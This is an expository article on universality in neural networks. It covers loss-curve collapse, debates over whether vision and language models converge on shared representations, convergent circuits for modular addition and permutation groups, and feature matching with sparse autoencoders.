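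In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that the curves collapse if three things match across sizes: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the fraction of training over which the optimizer effectively averages its updates. These vary within Meta's Llama-2 family, whose curves do not collapse. In one of the team's own training runs, a departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the raw loss began to rise.

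Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by dividing by the final training loss without subtracting the irreducible loss. By Qiu and colleagues' derivation, the collapse should not be exact under this normalization if the irreducible loss is nonzero. The larger experiment therefore supports the collapse as a practical tool more strongly than it supports Qiu and colleagues' explanation of it.

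### One curve for each architecture

The curve in these experiments is universal across model sizes. Bergsma and colleagues compared sizes within one type of transformer. Qiu and colleagues studied both transformers and fully connected networks but gave them different tasks, so their results cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the data. Each learning-rate schedule also has its own curve.

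A collapse within each architecture also does not suggest that different architectures share exponents. The derivation works for any positive values of μ and ν, so two architectures with different exponents could each collapse perfectly, but onto different curves. Similarly, in physics, showing that iron samples of different sizes follow one curve would not show that iron is in the same universality class as carbon dioxide.

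The method could still help compare architectures. With a constant learning rate, the shape of the curve depends on the exponents but not on the coefficients, which cancel along with the model size. Two architectures with equal exponents should therefore have the same normalized curve on the same data, even if one needs far more compute. For μ = ν = 1/3, the normalized loss a tenth of the way through training is 1.58. If both exponents were 5% higher, it would be 1.62. Detecting this difference of about 3% would require an accurate value for the irreducible loss and averaging over enough seeds to reduce the noise well below that level.

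## Whether internal representations converge as models grow

Networks with matching loss curves may have little in common internally, so another line of research compares their representations, the patterns of activations they assign to inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that these patterns become more alike as models become more capable, even when one model learns from images and the other from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić traced part of the apparent convergence to the way researchers measure similarity. Two other groups have since challenged their interpretation.

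### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A network represents each input as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors of two networks cannot be compared number by number, because they may have different lengths and their entries need not correspond. Researchers instead compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. If f(x) is a network's vector for input x, its similarity matrix has the entries

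K_ij = ⟨f(x_i), f(x_j)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean "multiply matching numbers and add up the results". Two networks represent a set of inputs alike if their similarity matrices are alike.

According to the hypothesis, these matrices are converging on a single matrix that reflects the statistics of the world that produced the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and the images and sentences in the data correspond to those shadows.

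Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. First, each task a representation must serve adds constraints, so fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. Second, larger models can compute more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best representation. Third, although large models could still fit the same data in different, complicated ways, neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues assume that this tendency gets stronger with size.

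The mathematical argument concerns an idealized world of separate events. Every sensor records each event in its own form and loses no information. A contrastive learner then learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Its best representation satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information. For two events that occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, it is log 10 ≈ 2.3. Pictures of the two events occur together exactly as often as descriptions of them, so a vision learner and a language learner arrive at the same similarity matrix.

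Real sensors lose information. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and it is hard to imagine a photograph that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that representations of two kinds of data can align only as closely as their shared information allows. In support, they found that more detailed captions aligned better with the images they described.

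### The vision-language experiment

In the main experiment, a vision model processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia and a language model processed their captions. For each image, the researchers found the ten other images with the closest vectors, and they found the ten closest captions to its caption in the same way. The score was the share of these neighbors that the two models had in common. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

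The alignment score rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict text. Better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. CLIP, a family of vision models trained on images paired with their captions, scored highest.

The scores were low in absolute terms, reaching only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that score, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbors. Unrelated models would share about 0.1, so the agreement is far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models.

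The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of architecture, since all the models were transformers. A separate comparison of 78 vision models included 61 convolutional networks. The models that performed well on a range of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. However, many of the 78 were trained on synthetic images, which may explain some of the variation among the weaker models.

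### Neighbor overlap and centered kernel alignment

The score in these experiments is the mutual nearest-neighbor overlap. Let N_A(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in network A, and N_B(i) the k closest in network B. The overlap is the average over all inputs of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where the numerator counts the neighbors that appear in both sets. Each input has n − 1 possible neighbors, so two unrelated networks have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024 this is 0.0098.

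Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole similarity matrices. It first centers each matrix, which removes the average similarity from every row and column. If K and L are the centered matrices of the two networks, then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²),

with sums over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if the matrices are proportional to each other.

A small example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose that each network represents an input by a single number.

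| Inputs | Positions in network A | Positions in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, kitten | −3.1, −2.9 | 0.9, 1.1 |
| Car, truck | −1.1, −0.9 | −3.1, −2.9 |
| Apple, pear | 0.9, 1.1 | 2.9, 3.1 |
| Chair, stool | 2.9, 3.1 | −1.1, −0.9 |

Both networks place each input next to its natural partner, so the nearest-neighbor overlap (k = 1) is 1, compared with 1/7 by chance. But they arrange the four pairs in unrelated orders. With one number per input, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is nearly 0 here.

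Two networks can have low CKA even when they rank the distances between inputs in the same order. Suppose four inputs form two pairs. The distance within each pair is 0.01 in one network and 0.99 in the other, and every other distance is 1 in both. The within-pair distances are the shorter ones in both networks, but the networks' CKA is only about 0.6.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real models differ in this second way. It predicted one model's squared distances from another's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that never falls. For 136 pairs of vision and language models, the curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than the line did. The models' distances therefore differ in their order as well as their spacing.

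Huh and colleagues first measured convergence with CKA and found only a very weak trend. They then switched to neighbor overlap, partly because CKA also counts exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. This is reasonable, but matching neighbors is a much weaker form of agreement than matching whole similarity matrices, which their idealized learners would reach.

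### Similarity that appears by chance

CKA can be well above zero for unrelated networks. The vectors in a wide layer can vary in many directions, and some of these will correlate by chance with directions in the other network. CKA sums squared correlations, so these chance correlations add up instead of cancelling out.

Shi and colleagues use a formula that gives the expected size of the effect. Pairing the inputs of two layers at random produces an average CKA of √(p_A p_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and p_A and p_B are the layers' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their vectors vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, the chance CKA is 0.05 for two layers of effective dimension 50 and 0.49 for two layers of effective dimension 500. The chance level of neighbor overlap is 0.0098 in both cases.

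Depth can also inflate CKA scores, because researchers usually report the highest score between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to have a pair that scores high by chance. Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise with size even if their representations are no more alike.

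To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layer pair. Many shuffles show which scores arise by chance. If τ is the score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.09, for example, while a neighbor overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

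They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure that uses all the distances, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbor overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They say the global trend "largely disappears", which is somewhat too strong for a remaining correlation of 0.45.

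A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after calibration. The models placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighborhoods.

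### Calibrating the best layer

Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold τ comes from the best score across all layer pairs after shuffling. For CKA, that score depends mainly on the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layers where the models are most alike. Calibration can therefore lower the score of a good match between two layers because of noise in other layers.

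Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.05, while a large model has a best score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.26 and 0.19, so the larger model appears less aligned. This is less likely to happen with neighbor overlap, because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

The group measured the effect in four families of language models. The size trend below is the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models. A value of 1 means CKA always rises with size.

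| Language models | Size trend of CKA before calibration | Size trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared the models at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

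This seems right, but it doesn't restore the original claim. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depended on whether the researchers clipped extreme values in the vectors, as Huh and colleagues had. With clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap, both after subtracting the average chance score. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. The reversal in neighbor overlap is especially awkward because both sides had agreed on that measure.

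### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on it, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters.

To separate them, the researchers needed a global measure that ignores the size of distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. Two networks score highly if their trees contain the same links. After calibration, all 204 vision-language pairs scored above chance, and the score generally rose with model size. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods.

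However, the tree partly reflects local structure, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In the example with eight inputs, both trees contain the four links within pairs, but the three links that connect the pairs are all different. The trees therefore share four of their seven links, or 57%, even though the networks arrange the pairs in unrelated ways.

Real models show much the same pattern. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by the trees of vision and language models were nearest-neighbor links. Nearly all pairs of models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, which is some evidence of common structure beyond neighborhoods. There was no established trend with model size.

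The other half of the argument holds up better. You and colleagues kept the same neighbors and tree links but gave less weight to those whose lengths differed between the two networks. If D_A and D_B are the two lengths, each relative to the typical scale of its network, the weight is

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / t).

A smaller t makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1 and 0.39 for t = 0.1. At t = 0.1, the average local score fell to 39% of its unweighted value and the global score to 35%. At t = 0.01, both were below 6%.

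Some decline is inevitable because the weights can only lower the raw score. The trend with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, at both the local and the global scale, which is more informative than the decline itself. The same happened for models of video and text. As models grow, they therefore group inputs in more similar ways, but the distances between those inputs converge much less.

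### The effect of a larger test set

An image's ten nearest neighbors may be only loosely related to it in a set of 256 images, but they are likely to be much closer matches in a set of 16,000, so comparing the same number of neighbors, k, tests finer distinctions in the larger set. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that the neighbor overlap between vision and language models collapsed on larger test sets unless k grew in proportion. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

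Shi and colleagues measured this with k = 10 and found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of images grew from 256 to 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. With more images, the models agreed on fewer fine distinctions, but the remaining agreement was harder to attribute to chance.

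The overlap fell more slowly for more closely related models, such as pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. The score of 0.16 in the original experiment therefore depends on the number of images as well as on the models, and would have been lower with more images and the same k.

### Why training might not produce agreement

Networks with different internal values can compute the same function, so lower loss does not by itself make representations more alike. If a network's output is a matrix W times an internal vector h, replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves every output unchanged but can greatly change the distances between internal vectors.

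Shi and colleagues tested whether representations converge in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input using only linear functions. Without regularization, none of 500 pairs of training runs were similar enough to count as agreeing on neighbors, distances or CKA, even with unlimited data. Each representation still depended on its run's starting weights. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples.

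In this network, a pressure towards small weights removed the difference, but more data did not. This supports part of the explanation Huh and colleagues give for the Platonic hypothesis, in which weight decay is one source of the preference for simple solutions. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from another linear model, where perfect convergence is possible but most of the solutions with the lowest loss do not have it.

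Representations in nonlinear networks may converge more than this theory suggests. Shi and colleagues trained small image networks on 250,000 examples and found that all 96 pairs of runs agreed on which inputs were neighbors even without weight decay, contrary to their prediction.

The loss function can also affect how much two networks share. In another simplified model, the group trained pairs of learners on data from the same source with two different contrastive losses. With about 17 billion examples, the two learners in 94 of 96 pairs ranked all the distances among eight test inputs in the same order. The distances still differed, however much data the learners had. This is one possible explanation of how networks can agree on relations but not on distances. The comparison of real vision and language models suggests that it is not the main explanation for those models.

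### Translation without paired examples

Another way to test for a common structure is to translate vectors from one network's space into another's. With paired examples, this is a standard fitting problem. Huh and colleagues describe several successes. In one, a single linear map translated a vision model's output well enough for a language model to answer questions about images.

Translating between two networks' vectors is harder without knowing which vectors correspond, because the translation can rely only on the overall shape of each set. Huh and colleagues expect this to become possible as representations converge, and suggest that convergence may explain earlier successes in translating between languages and between image styles without paired examples.

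Shared neighborhoods are not enough to translate between networks without pairs. In the example with eight inputs, both networks use the same eight positions, so a translator without pairs would match the two sets perfectly by leaving every number unchanged, but it would turn cats into cars and apples into cats. Correct translation requires the groups to be arranged alike, or at least some other clue to which group is which. Reliable success would therefore be evidence of global structure, which neighbor overlap can't establish.

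Jha and colleagues (2025) study this problem for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages. Text models learn from similar material, so translating between them is a weaker test of the Platonic hypothesis than translating between text and images. A flexible translator may also distort one space to fit the other, in which case its success would show that the two spaces contain corresponding information, but not that distances between points are the same in both.

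### What a shared representation would represent

Convergence between models does not show that they are converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes this point with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents dogs and badly lit horses and is always correct.

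Similarity matrices record how a network relates its inputs, but not which features of the world its internal states represent. Landau and Keren argue that determining what they represent would require looking at how the rest of the network uses those states. The measurements are compatible with a more modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that models may be alike partly because their makers often share the goal of human-like performance and choose designs that suit the available hardware. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is no agreement on what representations would converge to. One candidate is the matrix of pointwise mutual information, which was derived for one kind of learner in an idealized world.

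### Recurrence without a fixed point

Shared representations would mean that the insides of networks come out the same, which is recurrence rather than the insensitivity to microscopic details that defines a universality class in physics. Simon and colleagues nevertheless list common representations beside critical phenomena and renormalization group flow in a table of parallels between deep learning and physics. The parallel is loose, because none of the work on the Platonic hypothesis discussed here derives an exponent or a fixed point for representations. An ideal learner's training ends at the matrix of pointwise mutual information, but that is different from a fixed point in the physical sense, which is a description that repeated coarse-graining leaves unchanged.

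The closest thing to a critical exponent is the rate at which neighbor overlap falls as the test set grows. Shi and colleagues measured this rate as c, where the overlap is proportional to n^(−c) for a test set of size n. The median c was 0.57 between a vision model and a language model, 0.21 between two vision models, and only 0.01 between Pythia models with different seeds. These values describe how closely two models are related, and no theory predicts them.

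The group conjectures that pairs of models fall into three classes as the test set grows without limit. The overlap should approach 1 if the two representations differ only by a local change of scale, and a value between 0 and 1 if some other smooth map connects them. It should approach 0 if one network separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. This would classify pairs by their limiting behavior, which is similar, at least in spirit, to the physicists' approach. However, the proof is incomplete, and the experiments could not test the first class properly.

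Their work on training is perhaps more promising, because they test which changes affect which kinds of agreement. In the simplified models, changing the loss function altered distances but preserved their order, while removing weight decay disrupted both distances and neighborhoods. Physicists classify perturbations as relevant or irrelevant for a similar purpose. These tests do not yet cover changes in architecture. The 204 model pairs at the center of the dispute between the Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses also consist entirely of transformers, so testing whether the same agreement recurs across architectures would require training different designs on the same data with the same loss, then comparing them at fixed layers.

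## Whether networks learn the same features and circuits

A similarity matrix shows which inputs a network groups together, but not how the network computes its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network does from its weights and activations. To compare how networks compute, they look for matching features and circuits. How much they find in common depends on how closely they compare the networks and, in language models, on the tool they use to find features.

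### Early evidence from image networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether separately trained networks learn the same features. They proposed three ways to match neurons between networks. The strictest matches them one to one, a looser method matches one neuron to several, and the loosest matches groups to groups. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), Li and colleagues found that image classifiers reliably learn simple edge detectors in their early layers, while more meaningful features sometimes differ.

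Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, generalized the idea into the hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their main examples were curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Both types appeared in four well-known image architectures, and low-level features of this kind also formed in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects.

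Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal". They also noted that two neurons can respond to many of the same pictures without being the same feature, as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs would. Convincing evidence would be the same weights connecting the same features over several layers of each network. They did trace such weights within one network, where simpler curve detectors arranged along a curve feed into a more sophisticated one. When they set weights by hand to follow this pattern, they reproduced much of that detector's behavior.

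Extending the test to many image networks is hard, partly because nobody has a complete list of the features that a good solution needs. Testing networks trained on arithmetic is easier, because the task is fully understood and the networks are small enough to reverse-engineer.

### Modular addition by rotation

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs a logit for each possible answer c. It is trained on only part of the addition table, so it has to learn a rule to complete the rest.

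Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a network that had learned to add by rotation. It placed each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network can do this by multiplying coordinates, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and a similar identity holds for the sine. The logit for answer c is proportional to

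cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is largest when c is the correct sum.

With only one frequency, the correct answer scores barely higher than the best wrong answer: 1 versus 0.994 for p = 59. Networks therefore add up the results from several frequencies. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, for example, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores only 1.94.

Different seeds lead to different frequencies, but when p is prime this difference is rather superficial. Multiplying every number by k turns frequency 1 into frequency k and leaves the rules of addition unchanged, so no frequency has an advantage. Similarly, the theory of a magnet with no external field predicts that its spins will line up, but whether they point up or down is random.

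### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the order of the operations matters. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), a network has to predict the result of combining two rearrangements. It trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and is tested on the other 8,640.

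Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalized the rotation method to any finite group. They used what mathematicians call a representation of the group, which is unrelated to a network's internal representation. It assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

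1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal entries. The total is the logit for c. It is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

S₅ has six basic sets of matrices that a network could use, apart from a trivial one. The simplest is the sign, which is +1 for rearrangements made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The "standard" set consists of 4×4 matrices. Over 50 seeds, most networks used exactly two sets, usually the sign and the standard one. Some used other sets, but none used the largest, which consists of 6×6 matrices.

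Chughtai and colleagues checked the explanation by removing parts of a network whose loss was about 0.000002. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that encoded ρ(ab) for the standard set raised the loss to 7.55, worse than guessing at random (about 4.8). They found the same algorithm in transformers and fully connected networks trained on seven groups, with four seeds each.

"A Toy Model of Universality" concludes that networks share a family of solutions, which it calls weak universality. Its results are evidence against strong universality, the claim that similarly trained networks all learn the same features and circuits. Networks trained with different random seeds used different sets of matrices and sometimes a different number of them. Transformers consistently used fewer than fully connected networks, despite having more parameters.

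Unlike the frequencies for a prime modulus, the matrix sets of S₅ are not interchangeable, so a preference among them needs an explanation. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer sets with smaller matrices, but found only a loose tendency to do so. The networks also used the standard set more often than another set with matrices of the same size, even though that other set performs better for a given size of weights.

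### Different explanations of the same network

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments on S₅ and its six-object counterpart, but concluded that the network sorts rearrangements into classes called cosets rather than multiplying matrices. One such coset contains all the rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5.

Suppose the network has to compute whether two rearrangements in a row move object 1 to position 5. The answer depends only on where the first one puts object 1 and which position the second one sends to position 5. Suppose the five positions have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. A neuron adds the value of the first of these positions to minus the value of the second. The sum is zero exactly when the two positions are the same, which means that object 1 ends up in position 5. ReLU turns negative sums into zero,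 so a second neuron with the opposite signs detects those cases. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of object and position, identify every rearrangement of five objects.

Both groups tested their explanations by intervening on their networks, so success in such tests does not settle which explanation is right. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offers a third account and a stricter test. A program uses the proposed explanation to build an idealized network, then calculates how far the correct answer leads in that network and how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is large enough compared with that difference, this proves that the real network is correct on that input. The new account gave useful guarantees for most of the trained networks, while shortcomings in the coset account made it hard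 to turn into such a proof.

This dispute complicates any claim about universality because two teams studying the same type of network can describe its circuit differently. Different descriptions of two networks are therefore weak evidence that the networks themselves differ.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the rotation method the Clock and described another way to do modular addition, the Pizza. The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but averages the two inputs' points instead of adding their angles.

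On a clock face, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 15°. The midpoint of 11 and 2 lies in the same direction, and the midpoint of 4 and 9 lies in exactly the opposite direction. All three pairs add up to 1 modulo 12. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, and the network can find the sum from that line.

The midpoint's distance from the center depends on how far apart a and b are, which adds a factor to the logit:

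|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

If a and b are opposite each other, their midpoint is the center and the method fails. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 33% of the sums right, compared with 91% when it had three.

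The Pizza network was a one-layer transformer with constant attention, which treats both numbers the same way. A standard transformer appeared to use the Clock. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention continuously between the two designs and found that the learned algorithm changed abruptly at a certain attention strength. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. All the networks compared had perfect accuracy, so their answers alone would not have revealed the change. Zhong and colleagues call it an algorithmic phase transition, although they located the boundary by classifying training runs and did not derive any critical exponents.

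Many networks fit neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular arrangements of numbers, and the share was between 6% and 12% in networks with two to four layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity of modular addition. The difference may be partly due to the criterion for a circular arrangement, which required each of the four main directions of variation to follow a single wave almost exactly. A network that combines several circles could fail this test if one direction mixed two frequencies.

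### One abstract algorithm

The Clock and the Pizza may also be two versions of the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares the networks' computation to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, when the modulus is 91 = 7 × 13, the answer's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine the answer. If they are 3 and 10, the only possible answer from 0 to 90 is 10.

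In this account, a neuron receives one wave in a and one in b, both with the same frequency f. With modulus 66 and f = 11, each wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron treats numbers alike if they have the same remainder after division by 6. With modulus 67, the interval is no longer a whole number, so the neuron responds to an "approximate coset", a set of numbers near the peaks of the wave. Each frequency narrows down the answer in a different way, and only the correct answer gets full support from all of them.

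McCracken and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers. These waves described nearly all first-layer neurons well in every architecture. Describing neurons in later transformer layers required an additional term that depends on a + b.

The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. According to its formula, five random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 to give the correct answer a 90% chance of leading by at least a tenth of its own score. A modulus of 5,900 requires nine. The number of frequencies in the trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

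A description can be so abstract that every network fits it. This one partly avoids the problem, because the networks could have failed to show logarithmic growth. They also tended to use frequencies that divide 66 exactly, as expected if they were approximating the theorem. But the description leaves out large differences. With a modulus of 59, fully connected networks with one hidden layer and no trainable vectors for the numbers use all 29 possible frequencies. Adding a layer or trainable vectors reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues count both kinds of network as using the same algorithm and do not know why the change occurs.

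They also suggest that approximate cosets may explain how networks learn every group. Their evidence outside modular addition comes from Stander and colleagues, whose account of how networks learn permutation groups is disputed. They did not test the groups that fall between the cyclic groups of modular addition and the permutation groups.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They looked at the inputs to neurons of one frequency just after the attention step. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza method do. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in these networks.

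This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier measurements of the same two designs, in which the correct answer's logit depended strongly on a − b in the Pizza network but only weakly in the Clock network. If both networks start from the same disc, they presumably use it differently in later steps.

When a fully connected network received the vectors for a and b side by side instead of added together, the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring, rather than a disc. A torus has holes, so it differs topologically from a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still put them in one class, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs produces the disc.

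Whether networks learn "the same" way to add therefore depends on what one compares:

| What one compares | Result for modular addition |
|---|---|
| Final answers | The same in all successful networks |
| Abstract method | The same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention | A disc in Clock and Pizza networks, a torus when the two vectors enter side by side |
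| Effect of a − b on the correct logit | Strong in the Pizza network, weak in the Clock network |
| Number of frequencies | Depends on the architecture |
| Particular frequencies | Depend on the seed |

### Neurons shared by language models

Researchers have no known algorithm to compare a language model's circuits with, so they look for individual parts that behave alike in different models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each model and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons from different models. Only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model.

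These few neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Some made the next-token prediction more or less certain, some switched off attention heads (separate units within an attention layer), and others raised or lowered the probability of a particular set of tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training and found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next stage examined. Removing them significantly increased the loss.

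The models may have many features in common despite the low percentage. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If another network combined cat faces with guitars in one neuron, the two neurons would correlate poorly even though both networks detect cat faces. Superposition makes such mixtures common, so a fair comparison has to separate the features first.

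### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form. Let h be a vector of D activations from one layer of the language model. The autoencoder computes a much longer vector z of K numbers and then tries to reconstruct h from it:

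z = f(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

Here f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and many autoencoders leave out any nonlinear function in the second step, as here. The weights and biases are adjustable, while the language model itself stays fixed. Training minimizes the reconstruction error but also requires most entries of z to be zero for any given input. One common way to do this is to minimize

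‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_j|,

where the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on active entries. Another method, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

Each entry of z is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature of the language model. They interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, or by adding its direction (a column of W_d) to the model's activations and observing the effect.

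### Two autoencoders on one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the results depend on the autoencoder's random seed. They trained autoencoders that differed only in seed on the same activations from the same language model. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. They found disagreement between seeds in several layers of three language models. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders trained with the penalty on |z_j|, even at the same sparsity.

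The language model was identical in each comparison, so the disagreement must come from the autoencoders. A small example shows how it can arise. Suppose a network sees red or blue squares and circles, all four combinations equally often. It represents each color and each shape with its own direction, at right angles to the others and of length 1. Two different autoencoders with four latents can reconstruct its activations perfectly:

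- one has a latent for each property (red, blue, square, circle), with two active at a time;
- the other has a latent for each combination (red square, red circle, and so on), with one active at a time.

The training objective of a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 doesn't favor either solution, so the starting weights may decide which one it learns. If the columns of W_d have length 1, the penalty on |z_j| favors the combinations, because the active latents add up to 2 in the first solution and √2 ≈ 1.41 in the second. This might be one reason autoencoders with the penalty agree more often.

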